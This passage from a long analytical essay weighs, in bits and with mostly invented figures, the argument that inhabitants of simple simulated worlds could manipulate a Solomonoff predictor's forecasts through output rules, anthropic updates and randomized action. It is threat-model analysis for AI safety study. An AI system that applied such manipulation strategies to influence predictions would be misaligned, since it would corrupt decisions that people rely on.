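One might answer that a few hundred bits are trivial for a predictor with a lot of data. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter proved in 2001 that when a universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, it makes at most a multiple of the sequence's description length in wrong predictions. If the honest hypothesis takes 2,600 bits, the predictor will make at most some multiple of 2,600 mistakes, and an ordinary video camera records far more bits than that in a second.

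Kosoy and Appel discuss a version of this objection, in which the predictor has to make only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes before it does as well as any thousand-bit program. They reply that practical learning methods can be much slower. In a game where an agent has to guess an n-digit password and learns only whether each guess was right, the password takes a little over 3n bits to describe, but finding it can take $10^n$ attempts.

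Their other reply, which matters more here, is that data quickly eliminate the hypotheses that predict badly but can be slow to separate the few that predict well. If one of these few is malign and 500 bits shorter than the honest hypothesis, it starts out $2^{500}$ times as probable. A limit on the total number of mistakes also doesn't restrict when they happen, so it allows a wrong forecast on the one day that matters to the inhabitants.

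### Xu's estimates in bytes

The most detailed attempt to put real numbers on the rival's side is Xu's. He uses Conway's Game of Life as a rough lower bound for a universe that can give rise to beings with goals, and adds up three parts:

| Part | Xu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 bytes | a program that somebody wrote |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | a guess based on much simpler patterns |
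| Output rule | 2 bytes at most | an assumption that the inhabitants control a cell that is easy to name |
| Total | about 16 bytes, or 128 bits | |

He then gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the complexity of such a universe, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

Only the first figure comes from an existing program, and it depends on the programming language. Xu found four programs, the shortest six bytes long and the longest 96. He uses the shortest because the inhabitants can concentrate on predictors whose universal machine makes their world simple. A friend of his who writes such programs thinks the six-byte one contains about four bytes of information.

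This is a reasonable description of the inhabitants' strategy, but it doesn't let us use the minimum for every predictor. If the predictor's machine is the one that needs 96 bytes, the rival is 90 bytes longer, or 720 bits, which is more than the 550-bit threshold in the camera example.

People who build a predictor might also favor their own world unintentionally. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that a universe's laws make some kinds of computation look natural, and that its inhabitants will build their universal machine accordingly. This should make the honest hypothesis shorter. The commenter also thinks that in some universes the inhabitants' machine can instead make their world look more complicated than it is, and that these universes would be easier to attack.

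The eight bytes for the starting pattern are the least supported part of the total. Xu notes that the smallest pattern known to grow forever in the Game of Life has ten live cells, and that a variant called HighLife has a self-replicating pattern of twelve. He then supposes, while saying he is not an expert, that a pattern leading to intelligent life would fit in a square of eight by eight cells, which takes 64 bits to write down. But growing forever and self-replicating are much easier than evolving a civilization, and nobody has shown that any of the roughly $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ patterns of that size leads to life of any sort.

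If life needs a much larger and messier starting pattern, the description need not be much longer. A random square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a million bits to write out, but a short program can fill the square with a million digits that look random, such as the binary digits of pi. The pattern's description would then be only as long as that program, provided that life arises from most messy patterns. So Xu's guess could be right about the number of bytes even if it is wrong about small patterns.

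His two bytes for the output rule allow at most 65,536 rules. Those two bytes must specify both which cell to read and how often to read it. For the interval between readings, he suggests a very large number with a very short definition, such as a busy beaver number. This is the largest number of steps that any halting program of a given size can run. He simply assumes that the cell takes almost no information to specify.

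Xu's 16 bytes don't include the bits needed to choose which data to imitate. They correspond to the 300 and 250 bits in the camera example, which total about 69 bytes, well within his range. If we replace those 550 bits with Xu's 128, the rival needs a g of more than 128 to lead. The threshold is only 80 at the bottom of his range but more than 8,000 at the top, which is impossible to reach when the honest hypothesis is 2,600 bits long. Xu's range therefore includes values at which the rival leads easily and values at which it cannot lead.

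### The megabyte of conditioning data

On the other side, Xu estimates how much information a predictor's observations contain when somebody uses it for an important decision. These observations show that the decision is important and that the predictor uses a universal prior with a particular machine. Many programs don't simulate universes, many universes have no observers, many observers never invent the universal prior, and very few of their decisions are both important and made with it. Xu guesses that all this amounts to at least a million bytes of information. He infers that the programs consistent with these observations are at least that long, and that specifying a universe with suitable inhabitants takes at most 1,000 of those bytes. The rest could specify further properties that make the inhabitants more likely to want to influence this decision. He acknowledges that this reasoning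 may be backwards.

A short program can print a megabyte of data, such as a very long row of 9s. In the camera example, the honest hypothesis is a 325-byte program that prints the camera's entire record, however long that is. It also satisfies all of Xu's conditions, because it computes a world in which somebody uses a universal prior for an important decision. The conditions therefore can't narrow down the prior by more than 2,600 bits, the length of the honest hypothesis. They could narrow it down by a megabyte only if every program that contains such a decision and reads out its data were about a million bytes long.

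If the laws of our universe involve chance, or if it branches, specifying our history might still require a record of the chance events that led to this planet, this camera and this decision, and that record could easily run to millions of bytes. Dai avoids this by assuming universes that are deterministic and don't branch. But the inhabitants of the rival world would also have to pick out this history from all the others. The extra bytes would therefore be added to both hypotheses, like the 18,000 bits for a more complicated world, and the rival would still need a g greater than the length of its own world and output rule. Comparing 16 bytes with a million is misleading because the 16 bytes leave out the largest part of the rival's total length.

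Xu's suggestion for the spare bytes has the same difficulty. A longer rival program could specify a world whose inhabitants care especially about cameras in offices, so that the choice of data would take fewer bits to specify. This would help the rival only if it saved more bits on the choice than it added to the program. If the program needed 500 extra bits to produce such inhabitants, and they were $2^{400}$ times as likely to choose this camera, the choice would take 400 fewer bits and the rival's total description would be 100 bits longer.

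### Wyeth's demands on the two worlds

After changing his mind, Wyeth thought that the argument was not obviously illogical but asked a lot of Adversaria. His list of demands includes an intelligent species that the program doesn't have to spell out and that cares about influencing other mathematically possible worlds. The other demands are these:

- Adversaria has to be simple to compute. Any bits added to its laws or starting state are added to the rival's total.
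- Intelligent life has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time might be too long. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents.
- The inhabitants need a large amount of computing power for their simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with the inhabitants of similar worlds. This could be difficult, because no computable world can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the inhabitants may not be able to reason well about each other.

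On the last demand, Wyeth adds in the comments that the inhabitants of such worlds might push predictions in the same direction even without coordinating, if their values overlap.

He also requires Predictoria to be computable, and preferably simple, since otherwise Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. In the camera example, if Predictoria is complicated, the choice of data takes more bits to specify, unless g rises as well. He also requires that Predictoria's inhabitants be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately. This second requirement matters only for a predictor that considers whether it is in a simulation, not for an ideal one that just adds up programs.

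These demands reduce the rival's weight as separate factors only when we don't know which worlds meet them and have to estimate the fraction that do. If one simple world meets them all, the program for that world has whatever weight its length gives it, even if other worlds fail. Even if everything on the list holds, Wyeth doesn't expect the rival to start far ahead of the alternatives, and he thinks it loses weight over time as the inhabitants might have intervened but didn't.

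A late time can have a short description, which weakens the demand for early evolution. Writing out an arbitrary number of steps below $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits, more than the whole output rule in the camera example, but the number $10^{100}$ itself takes only a few characters. If the inhabitants are already in control by then, they can wait until that step to start writing their data. The difficulty returns if they have to be ready at a time with no short description, or if nothing they write can last until a time that has one. The output rule could instead start at a sign that intelligent life has appeared, but it would then need a description of that sign. This brings back Wyeth's objection that a program able to describe intelligence could point at the predictor directly.

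## Whether the inhabitants can control what their world outputs

In the camera example, the rival hypothesis has a 250-bit output rule. This figure assumes that the inhabitants can control something a rule of about that length would read. They can't check whether they do. They might learn all of their world's physics and its starting state, but no experiment could reveal the output rule, because it doesn't affect anything that happens in their world.

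Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who debated Christiano on this point in 2021, describes the situation using a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes by following a finite table of instructions. The machine reads random bits from an input tape, simulates the world on work tapes, and writes its results to an output tape that it can't read. Even if the output tape were an exact copy of one of the work tapes, the world's inhabitants would have no evidence of it.

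Two programs can compute the same world and differ only in their output rules. Their inhabitants are then identical and do the same things. If they write the camera's data in some place, they succeed in every program whose rule reads that place and fail in the others. Christiano therefore thinks of the inhabitants as living in all of these programs at once. They have to find places that rules with a lot of weight would read, but they don't have to know which program is theirs.

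In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests ways to read output from the Game of Life besides reading one cell at a fixed interval, such as reporting whether a certain pattern is present in a region or whether the number of live cells is odd or even. He guesses that cells alive at the start are easier to name than other cells, and that reporting a cell's value is simpler than reporting its opposite. He would therefore try to control the region around the cells that were alive at the start.

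### Early, fast and unreachable outputs

The shortest output rules may be useless to the inhabitants. Suppose life takes a billion steps to appear in a Game of Life world, and the rule reads one cell every million steps from the beginning. The rule prints about 1,000 bits before anyone exists to control it. If those bits are as unrelated to the camera's data as coin flips, they match it with probability $2^{-1000}$, which lowers the rival's weight as much as 1,000 extra bits of code would.

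Other simple rules read cells too often or too far away for the inhabitants to control. A rule might sample a cell at every step, and it may be physically impossible to build a device that sets the cell to any desired value that often. Most of our own universe is so distant that nothing we do could ever affect it, so we couldn't control the output of a rule that reads a random part of it.

In the 2018 post "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign" (listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*), X4vier objected that the inhabitants would need an unnatural output rule, since most simple ones start at the beginning of time. Christiano answered that the honest hypothesis has the same problem. A rule that reads a camera on Earth also has to skip the billions of years before the camera exists, then find the camera and follow it. Rules that start at the beginning of time are simple, but they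 don't predict the camera's data, so they don't compete with either hypothesis.

Since a late starting time can have a short description, the inhabitants needn't rely on rules that start early. Xu adds that they can deal with some fast rules by calculating the whole record first and broadcasting it later. If physics prevents this, they can use the simplest output they can control. A commenter on LessWrong suggests a rule that waits for a short trigger sequence in a particular place before it starts reading, so the inhabitants could take as long as they liked to prepare. A trigger of 40 arbitrary bits would occur by chance about once in a trillion readings. It would also lengthen the rule by about 40 bits, so the anthropic update in the camera example would have to exceed 590 bits instead of 550.

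X4vier accepted that both hypotheses need an awkward rule for finding their data. But on X4vier's view, finding the camera accounts for nearly all of the honest hypothesis's length, so the rival can outweigh it only if its own rule is much shorter. Christiano replied that the inhabitants can choose the least awkward output available, whereas the honest hypothesis has to specify this particular camera. His other two reasons, that the inhabitants can concentrate on important decisions and on predictors whose universal machine favors their world, are parts of the anthropic update and don't concern control of the output. The exchange ended in agreement.

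### Cohen's 127 bits

Cohen doubts that the inhabitants can choose an output at all. His example is a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and one input tape, all of which use only 0s and 1s. What the machine does next depends on its state and on the three symbols it is reading, so there are $10 \times 2^3 = 80$ possible situations. In each one, the output instruction is to write 0, write 1 or do nothing. If these three are equally likely, the number of possible output rules is

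$$3^{80} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{38}, \qquad \log_2 3^{80} = 80 \times 1.585 \approx 127 \text{ bits}$$

Cohen supposes that the inhabitants know everything about the machine except its output instructions. They might have discovered, for example, that state 7 organizes the large structures of their world. That gives them no reason to think the machine writes anything in state 7, because the prior chooses the output instructions independently of all the others. He argues that if they build a conspicuous signal, they are assuming that whatever is important inside their world is also important for its output.

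Intelligence doesn't help here. Let p(r) be the true probability of output rule r, and let q(r) be the probability that the inhabitants act as if r were the rule. Then

$$\sum_r p(r)\log_2 q(r) \;\le\; \sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r) \approx -127$$

On average, the inhabitants can't do better than a blind guess among $3^{80}$ rules. Being more intelligent doesn't help them, because they have no evidence about the output to reason from.

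Cohen also objects that a rational agent wouldn't stake resources on such a guess. He compares the inhabitants to a gambler with two slot machines. One always pays 0.9, and the other either always pays 0 or always pays 1, with even odds. A sensible gambler who will never see the results plays the first machine. If he instead flips a coin to decide what to believe about the second machine, and then acts as if he were certain, he plays the second machine half the time, for an expected 0.5, and the first machine the other half. He then averages 0.7 instead of 0.9. Acting on a randomly chosen belief can be a good strategy when the gambler can learn from the results, but the inhabitants never learn what their world has output.

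He also thinks that the inhabitants would look for the source of the output in the wrong places. They can influence a predictor only if their program still has a lot of weight after the predictor has seen the data, which means that few shorter programs print the same data. The data are therefore very unlikely to come from a simple region of their world, since a much shorter program could have produced the contents of such a region. The output probably depends on the most complicated features of their civilization, which are hard to change and which most of their neighbors would want to leave alone. Cohen imagines trying to influence the people watching our own world. The best he can think of is to live in a way that shows them that virtue is rewarded, and he considers even that unlikely to work.

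### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts the information theory but denies that it weakens his argument, because none of the $3^{80}$ rules reads a camera. If our physics were the Game of Life, a camera's record would be a pattern of magnetization on a moving hard drive, spread over an enormous number of cells. No rule of the form "write 1 whenever the machine is in state 7 and reads three 0s" could extract it. Extracting it would take many more states, so the honest hypothesis isn't among the rules Cohen counts.

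Hardly any of those rules are useful to the inhabitants, either. Two-thirds of the possible instructions write something, so if just ten different situations occur in the machine's first steps, only one rule in 59,049 writes nothing in any of them. If all 80 situations occur before life appears, the only rule that writes nothing until then is the one that never writes at all. So the 127 bits measure uncertainty about rules whose output almost no inhabitants could control and that never print a camera's record.

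Christiano therefore compares the ways of adding an output mechanism to a given physics, including those that need extra states. Most output garbage. He supposes that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of them read one particular camera and that $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The inhabitants' signal would then be $2^{400}$ times as likely to be read as the camera. Both numbers are made up, but they illustrate how the inhabitants can be almost certain to fail in any given program and still do far better than a camera that somebody built without thinking about output rules.

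The inhabitants' uncertainty about which rule applies also matters less than it seems to. Suppose there were $3^{80}$ equally likely rules that they could control. If they always write to suit the same one, they succeed in one program out of $3^{80}$. That program's length already includes the 127 bits that specify its rule, so adding a separate penalty for having to guess the rule would count the same bits twice. Picking the rule at random would give the same chance of success. If they can write to suit 1,000 rules at once, the penalty falls by ten bits, to 117, and if they can suit a million, it falls to 107.

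Christiano thinks a civilization could easily control many output channels at once if it spent billions of years on it. It could fire the data into space at unprecedented energies, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in the right pattern, or build a quadrillion cameras that all record the same thing. In a Game of Life world, it could write the data into a single cell over consecutive steps, which is much easier to read than a hard drive. Some of these methods would interfere with one another, so the civilization would have to choose between them.

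Cohen also questioned how the inhabitants could make a predictor expect a 1, since for every output rule that writes 1 in some situation, an equally likely rule writes 0 there. Suppose the camera has recorded 0100 and the inhabitants want the next forecast to be 1. They send 01001 as photons, with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A rule that reads the frequencies as intended prints 01001. The reversed rule prints 10110, which is wrong from the first bit, so the predictor has already discarded that program. The symmetry halves the weight of the inhabitants' programs, a loss of one bit, but it can't turn their 1 into a forecast of 0. The honest hypothesis also loses one bit, because rules that read a camera can be reversed too.

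This depends on the inhabitants knowing what the camera has recorded. Christiano agreed that they couldn't change, say, the share of all outputs that begin with a 1. Cohen later withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are completely ignorant. He conceded that if they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, the output becomes more likely to contain it. He still thought this gave them very little control and no precision.

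Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here. Cohen's bound limits how well the inhabitants can guess, but under the odds rule they only need to hold more weight than the honest hypothesis. The remaining objection is that rational inhabitants wouldn't bother trying to manipulate the prior.

### Acting one time in a hundred

Christiano's answer is that they could try with a small probability. The machine's input tape supplies random bits, so the inhabitants can let chance decide whether their civilization carries out the plan. If they carry it out with probability 1%, their expected cost falls by 99%, and the weight of the programs in which they succeed falls by a factor of 100:

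$$-\log_2 0.01 = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

Cohen objected that randomizing reduces what you gain along with what you give up. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $100, which is more than you would pay. If you bought them with a probability of 1%, you would spend $1 on average but get the shoes only one time in a hundred, so the deal would be no better.

The shoes would be a fair comparison if influence were proportional to weight, but it isn't. Christiano gives the example of rivals with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis. They hold 99.9% of the probability, and if they halve their chance of acting, they still hold 99.8%. The same calculation for a 1% chance of acting gives these shares:

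| Rivals' lead if they always act | Share of the forecast if they always act | Share if they act 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| 10 bits | 99.9% | 91% |
| 5 bits | 97% | 24% |

With a lead of ten bits, the inhabitants can randomize, use 99% fewer resources and keep most of their influence. With a lead of five bits, they lose control of the forecast if they randomize. The same reasoning resolves the slot-machine example, where the gambler's winnings are proportional to how often he plays the better machine and a coin flip can only lower them.

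So the 6.6 bits are trivial only if the rivals start far ahead. Christiano believes they do, and he calls the comparison a blowout. In his view, anyone who grants the rivals a lead of X bits has to argue that the inhabitants wouldn't act even with probability $2^{-X}$. He acknowledges that competition from other manipulators could also change the calculation, since a group that acts only 1% of the time may lose to a group that always acts. The inhabitants also gain by randomizing only if the predictor's forecast reflects how likely they were to act, which is true of an exact universal prior but may not be of a rough approximation.

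### Do the inhabitants' goals explain anything?

Cohen's more general objection is that Christiano's story needs extra bits in too many places. The inhabitants have to make a wild guess about the output and then commit resources to it. If goal-directed beings wouldn't naturally do these things, each step takes bits to specify, and their goals contribute little or nothing to the explanation. It might then take fewer bits to leave the inhabitants out. A program could search simple worlds for data that people use to make important decisions, and output those data in proportion to their weight in the universal prior. It would have the same advantage as the inhabitants in finding the camera, but no motive to start outputting false data.

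Cohen estimated both quantities in bits. The ranges are his 50% intervals for what he would estimate after another hour of thought.

| What the program has to specify | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data used for important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
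| They eventually make false predictions | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the inhabitants | 96 | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

Neither total includes the bits that pick out one camera from all the important data, because both programs need them. On these estimates, the inhabitants are 66 bits behind, so the direct search has nearly all the weight. Cohen later reduced the third estimate to 25 bits, which leaves the inhabitants 51 bits behind. His ranges are wide enough to reverse the result, and he derived none of the figures from an actual program.

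Christiano thinks the table is unfair to the inhabitants. If one program may search many worlds for important data, another may search them for a signal that inhabitants could have made. The second program wouldn't need separate entries for life, the starting time and the guess. It would only have to define what to look for, such as the string that occurs most often or the pattern in the highest-energy events. Christiano finds it extremely likely that some such signal is easier to define than "data on which an important decision depends".

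Cohen guesses that the two definitions are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He points out that a broader category can be harder to define. For example, a program that searches for prime numbers is probably shorter than one that searches for numbers with fewer than six factors, although every prime has fewer than six. Even if the inhabitants want to be found, a program that looks for their signals would also need instructions for choosing between conflicting signals and turning physical marks into bits.

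The fourth and fifth entries add up to 20 bits, so Cohen in effect assumes that only about one civilization in a million would attempt this kind of manipulation. Christiano called that surprisingly low but not indefensible. In the camera example, those 20 bits would turn a ten-bit lead for the rival into a ten-bit deficit.

### What would settle the dispute

According to Christiano, the inhabitants control all the important forecasts if a random program is more likely to print something they control than to print important data for any other reason. To show that this condition holds, he would have to specify a machine and a simple world, identify outputs that life in that world could control, and add up the weight of the rules that read them. He would also have to show that the signals stand out. He concedes that a camera on Earth has the advantages of coming earlier in history and having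 fewer interesting things around it, but he thinks these advantages are tiny. But a rule that selects the first or only structure of some kind might find an early camera easily and never reach a signal from the distant future.

Cohen would need a short definition of important data that works on the raw state of a simulated universe, much as Wyeth's honest program would need a short definition of intelligence. Christiano challenged him to describe a rule that reads a camera and is at least as simple as any rule that reads something a civilization could control. Cohen didn't offer one in the forum thread, but that is weak evidence that no such rule exists, and Christiano hasn't written out his simpler rules either.

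Even with a result about output rules, we wouldn't know whether anyone would use them. Christiano says his main uncertainty is whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to try.

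## Counting simple worlds against complex worlds

So far the camera example has compared one rival program with one honest program. But a forecast depends on the total weight of the programs on each side, and there are far more complex worlds than simple ones. A universal machine has up to $2^n$ programs of length n, each with weight $2^{-n}$. Kraft's inequality limits the sum of all the weights to at most 1, so the total weight of the programs of length n must approach zero as n grows.

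It can fall very slowly, though. One common way to build a prefix-free code is to begin each program with a header that gives the number of bits to come. The Elias delta code, an efficient way of writing such headers, takes 16 bits to announce 1,000 more. There are $2^{1000}$ programs with this header, each weighing $2^{-1016}$, and together they weigh $2^{-16}$, or one part in 65,536. Whole ranges of lengths compare as follows:

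| Bits after the header | Length of header | Weight of one program | Joint weight of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 15 | 8 bits | at most $2^{-16}$ | 1/32 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 16 bits | at most $2^{-528}$ | 1/128 |
| 524,288 to 1,048,575 | 28 bits | at most $2^{-524316}$ | 1/512 |

Programs of half a million bits or more are about a thousand times as long as those in the middle row, but their total weight is still a quarter of that row's total. Complex worlds as a class therefore have non-negligible weight, even though each one has almost none.

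Most of this weight is irrelevant to any particular camera, because nearly all long programs print something other than that camera's record. The exceptions include padded versions of the honest program. Inserting ten idle bits gives up to 1,024 versions, each with 1/1,024 of the original's weight, so together they might weigh as much as the original. But the rival's program has padded versions too, so the odds between the two stay about the same.

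### Pigeons and holes

A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* doubts that the argument holds up and complains that none of the objections Xu answers deals with the count. The reviewer writes that it is hard to compare the relevant numbers when people argue only in words. They would like to see at least an attempt to estimate how many worlds full of goal-directed inhabitants there are among programs shorter than some length m, and how many people who make decisions with a universal prior there are among programs shorter than some length n. They add that anyone who uses such a prior has to live in a world that allows huge computations, so the two groups might live in the same programs.

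The reviewer cites a commenter named Veedrac, who doubts that a small world could manipulate much larger ones. Veedrac argues that something in the small world has to interpret the information that points to the target. If evolved beings do this, that limits how complex the information can be, and Veedrac expects the simplest program to use a more powerful search procedure instead. If the beings simulate as many worlds as they can to interfere with all of them, they run out of room.

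Computing power limits how many worlds the simulators can run. The fixed weight of the program for their own world would limit them even if computing power were unlimited, because every target they imitate takes up part of that weight.

### One world and many targets

*Lambda Calculus Prior*, a forum post about priors based on different models of computation, describes a machine that flips a coin whenever it moves to the next place on its input tape. In the camera example, the first 550 flips spell out the rival's world and output rule with probability $2^{-550}$. Everything the inhabitants do happens within that event. If they imitate target t with probability q(t), the rival's weights at all its targets add up to

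$$\sum_t 2^{-550}\,q(t) \le 2^{-550}$$

because the probabilities q(t) add up to at most 1.

The inhabitants can't avoid this by writing many records at once. A program prints only what its output rule reads, so if they write 1,024 different records in 1,024 places, the output rules must distinguish those places. That takes at least ten bits on average, the same number as choosing one of 1,024 targets at random.

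A random draw from the universal prior yields data worth influencing with probability $2^{-g}$, so the honest hypotheses for all such data have a combined weight, H, of $2^{-g}$. The rival leads only if g is above 550, so that H is below $2^{-550}$. This means one simple world has to outweigh the honest hypotheses for all the important data in every world combined.

If g is 540, H is 1,024 times the rival's weight. The inhabitants could concentrate on a few targets, but the targets where they overtook the honest hypothesis could hold at most 1/1,024 of H. Cohen made the same point with a shortfall of seven bits, which leaves us with about a 99% chance of being safe. Civilizations in different worlds might concentrate on different targets, but only about 1% of them would choose ours, so the rivals would lose the same seven bits again. Veedrac also allows that highly coordinated agents might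 manipulate a very small fraction of worlds, but thinks this would matter only to those worlds.

Christiano prefers to count the targets directly. If the inhabitants choose evenly among $2^k$ predictions, the rival's total is 550 + k bits, which beats a 2,600-bit honest hypothesis when k is less than 2,050. This is the same condition as before, since k is 2,600 − g. He thinks k is rather small and finds it awkward to treat it as the difference between two giant numbers. Whether k is small depends on how many worlds contain anything worth influencing.

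### A count with numbers in it

Nobody seems to have made the count the reviewer asked for, but a toy version shows which quantities matter. Take all the programs with 2,000 bits after the header. In the Elias code, the header takes 17 bits, so jointly they weigh $2^{-17}$. Suppose one in $2^{100}$ of them computes a world containing one camera whose forecasts guide an important decision, and one in $2^{100}$ computes a world whose inhabitants try to influence such decisions. Let the pointer and the output rule take 600 and 250 bits, as before. All of these figures are invented, and they give

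| | Honest hypotheses in complex worlds | Rivals in complex worlds | One simple rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 17 + 100 | 17 + 100 | 300 |
| Getting the data out | 600 | 250 | 250 |
| Joint weight | $2^{-717}$ | $2^{-367}$ | $2^{-550}$ |

The 2,000 bits cancel because there are enough worlds of that length to make up for the small weight of each one. The honest hypotheses are therefore not at a disadvantage merely because their world is complicated. But rival hypotheses can also use complicated worlds, and here those rivals outweigh the one in a simple world by 183 bits. They also outweigh the honest hypotheses by 350 bits, the difference between a 600-bit pointer and a 250-bit output rule.

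That lead would shrink by 20 bits if manipulators were a million times rarer than predictors, and by another 20 if each world contained a million important cameras. With $2^{350}$ important data streams per world, the lead would vanish. The outcome therefore depends on how often a random program of any length prints something that inhabitants control, compared with how often it prints important data, rather than on the number of complex worlds.

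If manipulators and predictors share the same programs, as the reviewer suggests, that could protect some predictors. Suppose a 300-bit world contains an important camera that a 200-bit rule can find. The honest hypothesis for that camera takes only 500 bits, so it outweighs the simple rival even if the rival imitates nothing else. But the inhabitants can leave that camera alone and use their weight on predictors in more complicated worlds, so the existence of predictors that are easier to describe doesn't protect the owner of our 2,600-bit camera.

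### How large is the anthropic update?

Xu uses a no-free-lunch theorem to explain why the inhabitants can gain anything. No prediction method beats the universal prior across every possible distribution over strings, so the inhabitants can predict better in some worlds only by predicting worse in others. They accept this because they care only about worlds where good predictions bring them influence.

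Xu puts numbers on two kinds of selectivity. The inhabitants prefer predictors whose universal machine makes the inhabitants' own world simple, and he guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine. He also guesses, as a conservative figure, that one decision in a thousand is important. Then

$$\log_2 10^6 + \log_2 10^3 \approx 30 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 10^9 + \log_2 10^3 \approx 40 \text{ bits}$$

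He concludes that once we condition on a decision being important and on the machine behind it, inhabitants quite likely control a significant fraction of the prior. His figures don't support this. He estimates 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for the rival's world and output rule, so an update of 40 bits leaves the rival 88 bits behind. Even at the low end of his range, 80 bits, the rival is 40 bits behind. A commenter on his post also weighs the anthropic update against the inhabitants' universe and output channel.

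However, the two factors cover only part of the selection. The inhabitants also ignore programs that compute no world, worlds without observers, and the many objects in inhabited worlds that nobody uses to make decisions. On LessWrong, a defender of the argument supposes that one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which by itself would save about 50 bits.

In a 2020 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a writer named interstice allows for a much larger update. Interstice thinks our physical laws probably take only a few hundred bits, but the honest hypothesis for our experiences probably takes more than 10,000, because it has to specify a location in space and time, a way of reading the input, and a set of branches of the quantum wavefunction. The inhabitants can skip much of this, for example by considering only planets that eventually develop life. On interstice's figures,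 the 550 bits that the rival needs in the camera example would be less than 6% of the honest hypothesis's length. But a long pointer doesn't guarantee a large update, because the inhabitants still have to choose among all the branches in which somebody makes an important decision. If there are $2^{9500}$ such cases, they save only 500 bits on a 10,000-bit description.

In the camera example, Xu's upper figure gives g = 40. The rival then takes 3,110 bits, 510 more than the honest hypothesis, which makes it too long to compete. If our world contains only one camera the inhabitants care about, they save the whole 600-bit pointer, and the rival takes 2,550 bits, 50 fewer than the honest hypothesis.

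### An honest program with the same aim

Cohen's direct search also concentrates on important data, but it has no motive to turn false. Suppose such a program can define "an important prediction made with a universal prior" in 100 bits. It then has to pick our camera from the same set of data as the inhabitants do, at the same price of 2,600 − g bits:

$$L_{\text{search}} = 100 + (2{,}600 - g) = 2{,}700 - g$$

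The rival takes 3,150 − g bits, so it trails by 450 whatever g is. Nobody in the literature works out these three cases, and the arithmetic rests entirely on the example's invented figures:

| Case | g | Rival | Shortest honest program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's two factors | 40 | 3,110 | 2,600 | rival trails by 510 |
| Whole pointer saved | 600 | 2,550 | 2,600 | rival leads by 50 |
| Whole pointer saved, with a 100-bit search | 600 | 2,550 | 2,100 | rival trails by 450 |

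One hundred bits is only about twelve typed characters, and interstice thinks a short program with access to this set of data would be very hard to write. But the definition can be much longer than 100 bits and still work. The rival's world and output rule take 550 bits, so the search would still be 50 bits shorter with a 500-bit definition and would tie with a 550-bit one.

The search would also have to outweigh the complicated rivals in the toy count, which have a joint weight of $2^{-367}$. A 100-bit search would outweigh them by a factor of $2^{267}$, but they would outweigh a 500-bit search by a factor of $2^{133}$. So even a fairly short definition of importance might be too long if inhabitants who control an output are common among complicated worlds.

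### The lexical update

Interstice's post divides the anthropic update into two parts. The importance update restricts attention to data that guide important decisions. The lexical update further restricts it to predictors that use a particular universal machine. In Christiano's original argument, this second restriction helps the inhabitants beat even a short program that can search for important predictions.

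Suppose the camera's predictor uses machine V. A rival world that is simple on V has a lot of weight in this predictor's prior. Its inhabitants can discover that their world is simple on V and concentrate on predictors that use V, so the program doesn't have to specify V. The honest search starts only from the fact that somebody used some universal prior, so it needs extra bits to pick out the priors based on V.

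Interstice at first doubted that this gave the inhabitants a net advantage. In interstice's setup, important decisions are those that affect worlds that are simple on another machine, U. Inhabitants whose world is simple on V would naturally care about worlds that are simple on V instead. The harder it is to describe U in the language of V, the less they would care about controlling our decisions. Interstice expected this reduced interest to cancel the gain on average.

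Christiano replied that he still tentatively thought the update worked. The honest hypothesis also has to find our world using V, since V is the machine that the predictor uses, so the mismatch with U doesn't count only against the inhabitants. Interstice accepted this and restated the argument. Let Q(U, V) list all the places where somebody uses V for a universal prior, weighted by their effect on worlds that are simple on U. Even if a short program for Q exists, the two sides pay

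$$\text{search: } K_V(U) + K_V(V) + K_V(\text{us}\mid Q(U,V))$$

$$\text{inhabitants: } K_V(U) + K_V(\text{us}\mid Q(U,V))$$

where $K_V$ is description length on machine V. The inhabitants save $K_V(V)$, the length of a description of V in its own language. A program running on V doesn't come with such a description, so an honest search that needs one has to include it.

This comparison leaves out the program for Q, which takes 100 bits in the camera example, and the rival's world and output rule, which together take 550. The lexical update would therefore have to be worth more than 450 bits to put the rival ahead. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which would make the update worth only 20 to 30 bits. With his figures, a search that couldn't specify the machine would still lead by 420 to 430 bits.

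The lexical update also has an upper limit. If V takes 200 bits to describe in the search's language, the search can always include that description, so it never loses more than about 200 bits by starting without V. If one important predictor in a thousand uses V, the search can leave the description out and lose about ten bits. The lexical update is the smaller of these two losses, so it can be decisive only if V is rare among important predictors and long to describe.

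More data wouldn't remove this advantage. A rival that has reproduced the whole record keeps it, like any other difference in starting weight, even though universal priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes this convergence as a response to the worry that the choice of machine is arbitrary. The paper argues that this response is in tension with another one, that people can use computable approximations of the prior.

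### A trillion simulations

Wei Dai's argument, which Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, uses numbers differently. If a universe with the same physics contains a trillion simulations, and each has about as much weight as the real planet, their combined weight far exceeds the planet's.

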